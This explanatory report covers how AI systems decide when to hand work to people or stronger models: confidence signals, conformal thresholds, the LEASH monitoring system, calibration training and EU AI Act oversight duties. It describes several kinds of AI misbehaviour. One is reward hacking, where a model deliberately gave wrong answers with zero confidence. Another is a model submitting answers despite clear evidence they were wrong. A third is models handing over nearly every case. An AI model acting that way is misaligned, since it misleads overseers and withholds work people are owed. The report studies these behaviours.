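Raw scores of this kind also cluster near 100%. Fanconi and van der Schaar spread them out with the formula log(1/(1 − p)), where p is the raw score, which turns 0.9 into 2.3, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. They then use 100 marked answers to fit a curve from the stretched score to the actual chance of being right. Their fitting method also estimates how uncertain that chance is. If a small model's estimated chance of being right is too low, a larger model answers instead. If the estimate for either model is too uncertain,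 the question goes to a human expert. On general and medical questions, this cascade was usually more accurate than a single model, and it cost less.

Agreement among repeated answers is a useful signal because a model that doesn't know something often gives a different answer each time. Asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model might name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong variant on the next. The difficulty is that a model can also word the same answer in many ways, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" shouldn't count as a disagreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring disagreement in meaning. They have the model answer the question ten times. Another language model then compares the answers, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.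 The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups, with the formula that CLEAR applies to its routers' shares:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. If the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, the share of the ten answers in each group can be used instead. Suppose six answers mean one thing, three mean another and one differs from both. The three groups contribute 0.6 × 0.51, 0.3 × 1.20 and 0.1 × 2.30, which add up to 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to 2.30, when they all differ.

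Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, using open models from 2023. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on the exact wording and 0.687 for a classifier trained on marked answers. The classifier did even worse when the test questions came from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy can rank cases without marked answers, but converting 0.90 nats into a value for p requires them.

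Semantic entropy can mistake unimportant differences between answers for uncertainty. It did so when the question was the launch date of a British satellite television service, because some answers gave the year and others the full date. More seriously, it can't detect an error the model makes every time. If the insurer's model misreads a policy exclusion the same way on all ten attempts, the entropy is 0 and the claim goes through.

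Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids the repetition by estimating the entropy directly from the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a statistical estimate that needs less computation.

Hidden states can also show whether the present case resembles earlier failures. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, run a model on a set of practice tasks, save its hidden states and mark each one according to whether the work succeeded. They average the states from the successes to get one centre and the states from the failures to get another. For a new case, they compute

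u = d²(success) − d²(failure)

where d is the distance from the new hidden state to each centre. If the squared distances are 9 and 4, u is 5, so the new state is closer to the failures. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to a gap in a direction where the states normally vary little.

If the successes and failures form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the logarithm of the odds of failure equals half the score u plus a constant. With as many past failures as successes, the constant is zero, and a u of 5 would mean odds of about 12 to 1, or a 92% chance of failure. Wang and colleagues use only the ranking, not these probabilities. The method involves no gradient training, but the deployer needs past runs marked as successes or failures and access to the hidden states, which companies that sell models as an online service don't normally give.

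### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Many deployers can name an error rate they would accept, even if they can't put a dollar figure on an error. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such a target into a threshold without requiring calibrated confidence. It first attracted attention in this area through *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), which studied a robot whose instructions might be ambiguous. If the robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, it should ask which one.

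Their system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the harness adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the harness reads the probability of each. These probabilities may be inaccurate, so Ren and colleagues collect 400 example situations, have a person mark the right option in each, and note the probability the model gave it. Suppose the target is to keep the right option 85% of the time. They find the threshold that the right option's probability met in 341 of the 400 examples (401 × 0.85, rounded up), say 30%. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 30%. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise it shows the person the options and asks.

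The guarantee assumes that the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples. If it does, its right option is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of the right options from all 401 situations. The chance that it falls within the best 341 is 341/401, just over 85%, so the robot keeps the right option at least that often. Ren and colleagues make the cut a little stricter, so that the target holds for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn.

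In tests with a real robot in an office kitchen, the chosen plan was right 87% of the time, and the robot asked for help in 67% of cases. Without help, the plan was right only 62% of the time. A rule that kept adding options until their raw probabilities passed a set total did equally well but asked in 81% of cases. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still got 87% of the plans right but asked in 86% of cases. The guarantee therefore holds even with a poor signal, but people have to help more often.

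KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover execution, and the robot completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. If the person chose wrongly a tenth of the time, the success rate of a robot that asked in 67% of cases would fall by up to 7 more percentage points. Preparation takes little work, as marking the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

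A set of possible answers suits a robot that can ask "this bowl or that one?" but is less useful to a claims system that must either settle a claim or pass it on. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes how later methods for language models moved from sets of answers to a single threshold for accepting an answer. Conformal risk control sets that threshold to limit the average of a chosen loss, such as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Ordinary calibration, as *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) explains, fits a scale that aims to make confidence match accuracy on average, but it doesn't limit how often the system sends a case the wrong way.

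Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a version that a deployer could follow. The deployer collects marked answers with their confidence scores and starts from the highest threshold. At each threshold, they take the error rate among the answers above it and add a safety margin:

error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ target

where n is the number of answers above the threshold and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. They keep lowering the threshold until the sum exceeds the target, and use the last threshold that passed. The margin is large for small samples. With δ at 10% and a target error rate of 10%, 200 accepted answers give a margin of 8.7 points, so at most two of the 200 can be wrong. With 1,000 accepted answers, the margin is 3.9 points and 61 can be wrong. Kotte tried tighter margins as well, and they raised the number of successful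 certifications at strict targets from 51 to 80. That was out of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, so most failed even then.

Many of these failures had nothing to do with the margin. Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10%. Even a perfect signal, which handed over only wrong answers, would have to hand over about 16 of them before the remainder met the target. Kotte shows that any valid method must hand over at least

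(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the cases, where μ is the model's error rate and α is the target. For a model that is wrong 42% of the time the floor is 35.6%. A deployer can work this out before choosing a signal, and if the answer is more cases than the staff can review, no cleverer threshold will help.

Deployers also need to check which error rate a guarantee limits. Suppose the model would settle 100 of the insurer's 1,000 claims wrongly, and it hands over 300 claims, including 80 of those 100. It settles the other 700 and gets 20 wrong, which is under 3% of the claims it settles but 20% of the claims it would have settled wrongly without review. An insurer worried about its average costs would look at the first rate, and one worried about fraud would look at the second. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) targets the second kind of rate in a system that screens language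 models' responses for safety, aiming to let no more than a chosen share of the unsafe responses escape human review. An automated judge rates each response eight times, and the share of "safe" votes is the confidence. On one of the paper's two benchmarks, the two most economical methods slightly exceeded the chosen share.

All these guarantees depend on exchangeability, meaning roughly that new cases come from the same source as the marked ones. This often fails in practice. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 16 of these transfers, the model's error rate on the second dataset was already above the target, and in 14 of those the accepted answers also exceeded it. Continually adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived didn't fix those transfers, though it helped a good deal when the cases changed gradually. The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay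 the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes models that answer alone while the deployer sets the threshold but read other models' answers once in use. Reading those answers shifts the models' confidence, so the guarantee no longer applies.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring for drift and resetting the threshold when the drift passes a limit, which requires a search but no training. Someone would still have to label the new cases. The paper also leaves open how people should review the cases the model declines to judge.

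### LEASH: a handover that keeps watching

Wang and colleagues used their hidden-state score to run a complete handover system, LEASH, for agents that operate a desktop computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. A cheap open-weight model starts each task, and Claude Opus 5, a much stronger and more expensive model, takes over if necessary. Opus 5 also acts as a manager, splitting the task into subgoals and checking the screen for whether the agent has completed each one.

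To prepare the system, the researchers had each of four cheap models attempt 99 practice tasks with no handover. They saved each model's hidden state after it read the task, labeled with the final result, and again after every action, labeled with whether the manager judged the subgoal complete.

LEASH has two gates. The first scores each task before the cheap model starts, and hands over if the score falls in the range of the riskiest quarter of practice tasks. The second scores each action in the remaining tasks, and hands over as soon as a score exceeds its threshold. Wang and colleagues wanted to hand over half of all tasks, so the second gate had to catch a third of the remaining three-quarters (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50). They set its threshold using only the highest action score from each practice task. Using every action score would have handed over too many tasks, because a task can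 have dozens of actions and one high score is enough to trigger the gate. Both thresholds are based on the share of tasks to hand over, with no estimate of the harm an error would do.

After a handover, most systems stop checking the stronger model. LEASH keeps checking, but it can't read Opus 5's hidden states, so it uses the cheap model's instead. Every third step, the cheap model reads the history and proposes an action, which the harness doesn't carry out. The harness scores the hidden state behind that proposal. If the score is higher than 90% of those from the practice steps, the harness discards Opus 5's pending action and prompts it to reassess its progress with more reasoning effort. The harness does this at most six times per task, and stops once two of these interventions have changed Opus 5's next action.

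The test used 262 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. In the table below, random handover means sending about the same share of tasks, chosen at random, to Opus 5.

| Cheap model | Success alone | Random handover | LEASH | Tasks handed over by LEASH | Cost per task with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.37% | 59.98% | 67.18% | 45.4% | $0.36 |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.04% | 55.41% | 66.03% | 43.1% | $0.35 |
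| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.91% | 63.30% | 69.85% | 51.1% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.40% | 61.72% | 73.66% | 64.1% | $0.41 |
| None (Opus 5 throughout) | n/a | n/a | 72.90% (no LEASH) | n/a | $0.51 (no LEASH) |

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, LEASH succeeded on 73.66% of tasks at $0.4117 per task, compared with 72.90% at $0.5094 for using Opus 5 every time. LEASH was 19.2% cheaper, and the success rates are best treated as equal because they differ by only about two tasks. With the other three cheap models, LEASH fell 3 to 7 points short of Opus 5 but cost around 30% less.

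In one example from Wang and colleagues, the cheap model was trying to make the fonts in a presentation uniform and kept clicking on a macro window that didn't respond. LEASH handed over at the eleventh step, and Opus 5 abandoned the window, wrote a short script and finished the job. When the cheap model ran without the handover, it used up its 50 actions and failed.

It is harder to tell which parts of LEASH matter. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, adding the manager raised success from 37.40% to 41.15%, adding both gates raised it to 67.94%, and adding the checks after handover raised it to 73.66%. That last step added about 15 successful tasks, but the checks triggered in only 31 tasks, where successes rose from 15 to 20. The other 10 or so came from tasks in which the checks never triggered, most likely because of differences between runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated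 the effect of the checks. The value of the gate at the start is also doubtful, because the gate on actions alone reached 71.65% without the later checks, compared with 67.94% for both gates.

The score is only moderately good at telling successes from failures. Its AUROC for single actions was 0.609 and 0.575 in the two cheap models for which Wang and colleagues compared signals. LEASH still beat random handover by 6.55 to 11.94 points at about the same handover rate, so even a weak signal can be useful when a system checks it at every step.

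LEASH hands over to a stronger model, though, so its savings can't justify handing over to a person. If the insurer sent 64% of its claims to staff at $5 each, it would spend an average of $3.20 per claim on reviews, more than six times what a task cost with Opus 5 throughout. That would be worthwhile only if staff did something a stronger model can't, such as phoning the customer or taking responsibility for the decision.

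### When a handover can't help

LEASH's score estimates how likely the cheap model is to fail. Wang and colleagues prove that handing over the riskiest tasks at the start is the best use of a fixed budget, but only if a higher score also means a greater benefit from handing over. They note that this condition may not hold if both models struggle with the same tasks. The threshold rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that the overseer's error rate h is the same for every case.

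In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that finds and moves objects in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The simulation let them return to the same moment in a task and try each option: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. When the estimated chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time, and quitting was best 48% of the time because nobody could still have saved the task. The two kinds of case were mixed together at all levels of estimated risk, so no threshold could separate them.

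Recalibrating a confidence score changes the numbers but keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't help separate the cases to hand over from the rest. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated one such score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the decisions based on it did not improve.

They then trained a small separate program on the outcomes of the different options, without changing the agent's weights. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model, a rule based on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the tasks and succeeded on 37%. The new program handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task led to success on only 40%, so some handovers must have caused failures on tasks that the smaller model would have finished.

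The advantage was much smaller in three other settings, two of which involved the model rechecking its own answers to maths or factual questions. On the maths problems, a weak recheck seems to have limited the advantage, which grew more than fourfold when Zhang and colleagues replaced the recheck with a step that supplied the right answer. On the factual questions, the same change hardly increased it, which suggests that the risk score was already enough for most of those decisions. Collecting the outcomes also roughly doubled the resources needed for the practice runs, though a quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the benefit. Deployers outside a simulation have a more basic problem, because their records show only the result of what they did. An insurer, for example, can't settle the same claim in three ways to see which turns out best.

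## The case for training models to hand over

A confidence threshold in the harness suits decisions that arrive one at a time, as insurance claims do. An agent that repairs software makes hundreds of small choices during a task, and each time it goes ahead without asking, it in effect decides not to hand over. The threshold behind those decisions is usually a by-product of the model's training, not something anyone chose.

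Models differ in how readily they hand over, so a prompt or threshold that works well with one may fail with another. If the insurer moves to a newer model, its staff might receive twice as many claims, or hardly any. Training could teach a model to hand over more often when told that mistakes are serious and less often when told that they are minor.

### Eight models with different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the threshold rule, also measured the thresholds that models follow when nobody sets one. They tested eight models, two from each of four families, on large sets of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

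Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700), then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or hand over to a person. The hint showed every model how likely it was to be right, so differences in how often they handed over mostly reflect their habits rather than their knowledge of loans.

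DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted each model's handover rate against the accuracy given in the hint, fitted a straight line, and found the accuracy at which the model would hand over half its cases. They call this the model's implicit threshold.

| Family | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91% | mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: over 100% |
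| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: over 100% | Small 24B: 85% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line never falls to one half, because the model handed over most cases even when, according to the hint, its prediction was almost certainly right. The thresholds of the two Qwen models differ by 25 points, and those of the two GPT-5 models by 38. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the larger Qwen model had the higher threshold of its pair and the larger GPT-5 model had the lower.

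None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts in this part of the study gave no costs. But on claims where the model is 80% likely to be right, GPT-5-mini would tend to settle the claim and GPT-5-nano would tend to pass it to staff, and the insurer would learn this only by testing them. A single threshold also simplifies what the models did, since some handed over more often at certain points when the hint gave a higher accuracy.

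DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model handed over 30% of loan cases without a hint, and also 30% with a hint of 85% accuracy, they inferred that it was behaving as if it were 85% accurate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

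GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80% against a true 78%, because its errors largely cancelled out. It was 38 points too low on one group of loan cases and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. The inference assumes that a model hands over for the same reasons with and without a hint. The models never stated their confidence, so the figure of 201 describes how they behaved and may not match what they would have said if asked.

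Correcting a model's overconfidence wouldn't necessarily correct its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of the models, yet it was among the most cautious.

### Telling a model what a mistake costs

The easiest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt how much worse a wrong action is than a handover. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as handing over, which means a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tried having the models reason at greater length before deciding. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by this rule, whether or not its prediction turned out to be right.

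| Change to the baseline | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The first and third rows are an unfair test of the models, because they had to match a cost ratio they hadn't been told. The second row is a fairer starting point, and there more reasoning gained about 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. These gains are less certain than they look, because the runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

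Even with both changes, Qwen made the more expensive choice about one time in five and GPT-5-mini about one time in eight. That is a lot of mistakes for such an easy problem. The hint gave the accuracy and the prompt gave the costs, so the models only had to check whether one number was below 75%.

### What fine-tuning taught

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that all follow the same steps. The model reads the accuracy from the hint, subtracts it from 100% to get the error rate, and multiplies that by the cost ratio, which is the cost of a mistake divided by the cost of a handover. If the result is more than 1, it hands over. With a hint of 91% and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 0.09 × 4 = 0.36, so the model acts. With a cost ratio of 20, the result is 1.8, so it hands over.

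The training examples covered bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and four ways of wording the costs. The film ratings were held back for testing. The tuned model made the right choice 100% of the time on every set, including the films, except for hotel bookings with one wording, where it scored 98.3%. It erred there only on ties, where acting and handing over had the same cost.

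Those results depended on including the accuracy in every prompt. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed it, the score fell to 84.7% on bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still went through the same steps, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%.

The 84% also makes the model's judgment look better than it is. A model that always assumed it was 80% accurate would act when a mistake is two or four times as bad as a handover and hand over when it is at least eight times as bad, whatever the case. Those choices are usually right at the extremes. When a mistake is 50 times as bad, handing over is better unless the prediction is at least 98% likely to be right. When it is four times as bad, the details of the case matter far more, and the tuned model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

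The fine-tuning had taught the model arithmetic that a few lines of code in the harness could do without error. The training may still be useful for an agent whose tools report their reliability in ordinary sentences, since the model learned to find the number in text about an unfamiliar subject. But for most decisions, nobody has that number to supply.

### Teaching a model what it doesn't know

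Training might supply the number too. In the research that Liu and colleagues survey, people as young as three get better at judging their own performance with practice. Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to language models.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, made an early case for training. They found that open models of the time gave poorly calibrated confidence scores when asked, and that more accurate models were no better calibrated. So they collected a model's answers, marked each one right or wrong, and fine-tuned a small set of added weights to predict the mark. About 1,000 marked answers were enough to beat methods that need no training, and adding more helped less after about 5,000.

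Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the tuned models had learned. They kept the questions and the marks but replaced the model's answers with other, wrong ones, so the training could teach only which kinds of question the model tends to fail. This version did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than the normal one. They compare it to an English speaker who has a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language, and can use it to guess when the friend is likely to make one without understanding the languages.

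In another experiment, Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 did itself. The training seems to have made the models better at judging answers, without relying on any special access to their own workings.

Developers have since made reasoning models much more accurate with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model loses nothing by guessing under this scheme, and it has no reason to report its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence with each answer, and changed the reward to

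c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

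Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after deleting some of the relevant paragraphs. Ordinary training left a calibration error of 0.37, and training with a new reward reduced it to 0.03. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34. This is good evidence that prompting can't replace training, at least for calibration in a small model.

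The evidence is weaker for discrimination, which determines which cases go to a person. On the same questions, the newly trained model had an AUROC of 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 that Damani and colleagues got from the token probabilities of the ordinary model's answers. A deployer with marked answers could rescale those probabilities and do about as well without retraining. The new reward helped more on six unfamiliar sets of questions, where the AUROC was 0.68 compared with 0.60 for token probabilities, but the model's calibration error on those sets was still 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

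### When the reward teaches the wrong lesson

Small changes to the reward can have large effects. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tried doubling the penalty for misplaced confidence. (This is a different Tan from the one who developed CLEAR.) The average reward for an honest model then becomes

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

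which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model can avoid the loss by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero, which earns almost exactly 0.

A 3-billion-parameter model learned to do this. On a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs, its accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% under ordinary training. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of maths problems, even on the easy ones, but hardly changed on another, so a developer who tested only on the second set would have missed the fault.

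Answering "Unknown" to a hard question could be a sensible form of handover, but here the reward had fixed the threshold at 50%, and a deployer might want 20% or 95%. Tan, Lin and colleagues build on a scheme by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which the developer chooses the threshold. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At the insurer's threshold of 75%, a wrong answer would lose 3 points, so the model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Tan, Lin and colleagues prove that combining these rewards over a range of thresholds gives the model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. The original reward from Damani and colleagues also gives no such incentive, and in the experiments, models trained with it had accuracy close to that of ordinarily trained models.

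Training a model to hand over also risks catastrophic forgetting. Damani and colleagues added a short round of fine-tuning on 500 examples before reinforcement learning on maths problems. This gave the best calibration of any method they tested, but the model's accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell from 47.8% before any training to 43.8%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 52.5%. So a model trained to hand over needs retesting on unrelated abilities.

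### Training models to ask

Sometimes a model needs only a fact from a person and can make the decision itself. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask for such facts. They removed or blurred three to five necessary details in each of 300 software and database tasks. One database question mentions "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The model being tested could question a simulated person, played by another language model, which revealed a detail if asked about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

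With all the details supplied, four leading models from early 2026 completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing details, they completed 5% to 39%. They failed in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per task and uncovered 14% of the missing details. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked between six and seven, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the details, the most of the four, but in 8 of its 20 failures of one kind it submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is a failure of control rather than monitoring.

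These habits can change quickly. GPT-5.5 uncovered more than half the missing details, about twice as many as GPT-5.4.

Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask for missing details. The model earned 0.3 for a question about a missing detail and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus at the end for the share of details it had uncovered. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a one in four chance of being relevant, so this reward also sets a threshold.

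Scale AI, which employs the researchers, reports that the model's score for asking questions rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The score combines the relevance of the questions with the share of details they uncovered. A model trained on only one kind of task also improved on the other, though by less. This is the best evidence so far that asking for help is a general skill that training can improve.

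But the test used only 30 tasks of each kind, and every task had something missing. A model that had learned to always ask questions, even when the instructions were complete, might have done just as well. The simulated person also replied at once and always had the answer, so the test didn't measure whether the model could judge if a question was worth somebody's time.

### When the deployer can't train the model

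Nearly all these training results come from open models. A deployer that uses a commercial model over the internet often can't retrain it, and OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning. The provider could do the training, but it doesn't know what a wrongly settled claim costs a particular insurer, so it would have to train the model to respond to the costs the deployer puts in the prompt, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did. A deployer that does retrain a model may also take on new legal duties, and it will have to repeat the work when it changes models.

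It takes less computation to leave the language model unchanged and train a small separate program to predict when it is wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) does this for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a rule. The model's answer can be yes, no, not enough evidence, or unclear rule. The predictor combines that answer with the model's token probabilities and stated confidence to estimate the chance that the model is right. It is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of these signals, trained on about 3,500 labeled examples.

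The separate answers for missing evidence and unclear rules also help decide where a case should go. A senior reviewer can judge a blurry video, but if the rule is unclear, somebody needs to rewrite it.

On a set of English texts, the predictor ranked GPT-4o mini's answers better than the best simple rule based on token probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.93 versus 0.84. It sent 148 cases to reviewers instead of 331, and Bachar and colleagues calculate that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38.

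Those dollar figures overstate the saving because Bachar and colleagues' formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, by leaving the error out of the losses and then also subtracting its cost. The published scores imply that the predictor caught about 105 of the model's 150 errors. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so the predictor's 148 reviews cost as much as 95 errors, and the net gain was worth about 10 errors. The simple rule caught about 117 errors, but its 331 reviews cost as much as 212, so trusting the model every time would have been cheaper than using the rule.

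The predictor was less reliable on a set of videos in 12 languages, for which Bachar and colleagues had only about 800 training examples. It still helped GPT-4o mini, but it brought no saving for two of the open models, and for one Gemini model its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the simple rules. Step-by-step reasoning made matters worse because it raised the models' confidence without improving their calibration. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had found that reasoning helps, but their models already had the accuracy and only needed to use it.

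A separate predictor can also act while the model is still writing its answer. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), the system estimates the model's chance of success and, at each step, either lets it continue or hands over to a stronger model.

Bachar and colleagues' method needs token probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a way round this, based on the finding that Mistral could judge LLaMA's answers. A deployer could train an open model to judge a closed model's answers, using only their text and a set of marked examples. The deployer would need to check the judge against new examples whenever the provider updated the closed model.

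## The case for a human with the power to override, and the objection that it shifts blame

A system that uses a confidence threshold, or a model trained to hand over, determines when a person gets involved. European lawmakers and many philosophers think people should keep that choice. They want a person to be able to understand and refuse any decision that could lose somebody a job or a loan, and to stop the system, however confident it is.

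One argument for giving a human the power to override a model is that the model's confidence doesn't show whether its standard is a good one. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications and tells it to favour people with unbroken careers. The model may confidently reject a woman who spent three years caring for a parent, because the rejection is correct by the employer's standard. No confidence threshold would send her application to a recruiter. A recruiter who read it might realise that the standard is unfair and possibly unlawful. The woman could also explain the gap to someone who could change the result.

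### The responsibility gap

Another argument concerns who answers for harm. People normally hold someone responsible only if that person had some control over events and could have known what would follow. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine both conditions. Engineers can work out what a program will do if they write it rule by rule, but when they train a machine, they choose the examples and the method and can't fully predict the resulting behaviour. The operator who switches the machine on knows even less. If it harms someone, blaming the engineers or the operator may be unfair, and blaming the machine is pointless.

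Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning in use. A language model with fixed weights doesn't, but its provider still can't predict how it will respond to millions of different inputs, so the responsibility gap remains. Adding a person at the moment of decision may close that gap, depending on what the person knows and can do.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define this in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), whose title phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They proposed two tests, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) restate for AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The tracking test is whether the system's behaviour follows the reasons of the relevant people, so that it would change if those reasons changed. If the employer decides that career breaks shouldn't count, the screening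 system should stop counting them. The tracing test is whether at least one person involved in designing or running the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it. If neither the recruiter nor anyone else knows that the model penalises career breaks, the system fails this test.

Neither test requires a person to approve each decision, so a system could pass both while running on its own for long periods. Having a recruiter sign every rejection also doesn't guarantee that a system passes either test.

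### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some of this a legal duty. Its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. They cover the employer's screening system but probably not an insurer's model for settling small claims, because the Act's insurance entry concerns risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

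Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, the overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
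- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

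The European Commission's May 2026 text of *Article 26* lists deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think using it as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, and report serious incidents. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell job applicants when one is involved in decisions about them.

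Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can also become a provider, with the heavier duties of that role, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that didn't have one. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants would meet the last condition, and would have to design the oversight as well as staff it.

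Leaving the weights alone doesn't avoid this, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on retraining. It covers a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the employer lowered its handover threshold from 75% to 50%, recruiters would see fewer cases, and the change might count as a substantial modification unless the provider had allowed for such a setting. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines about this in June 2026.

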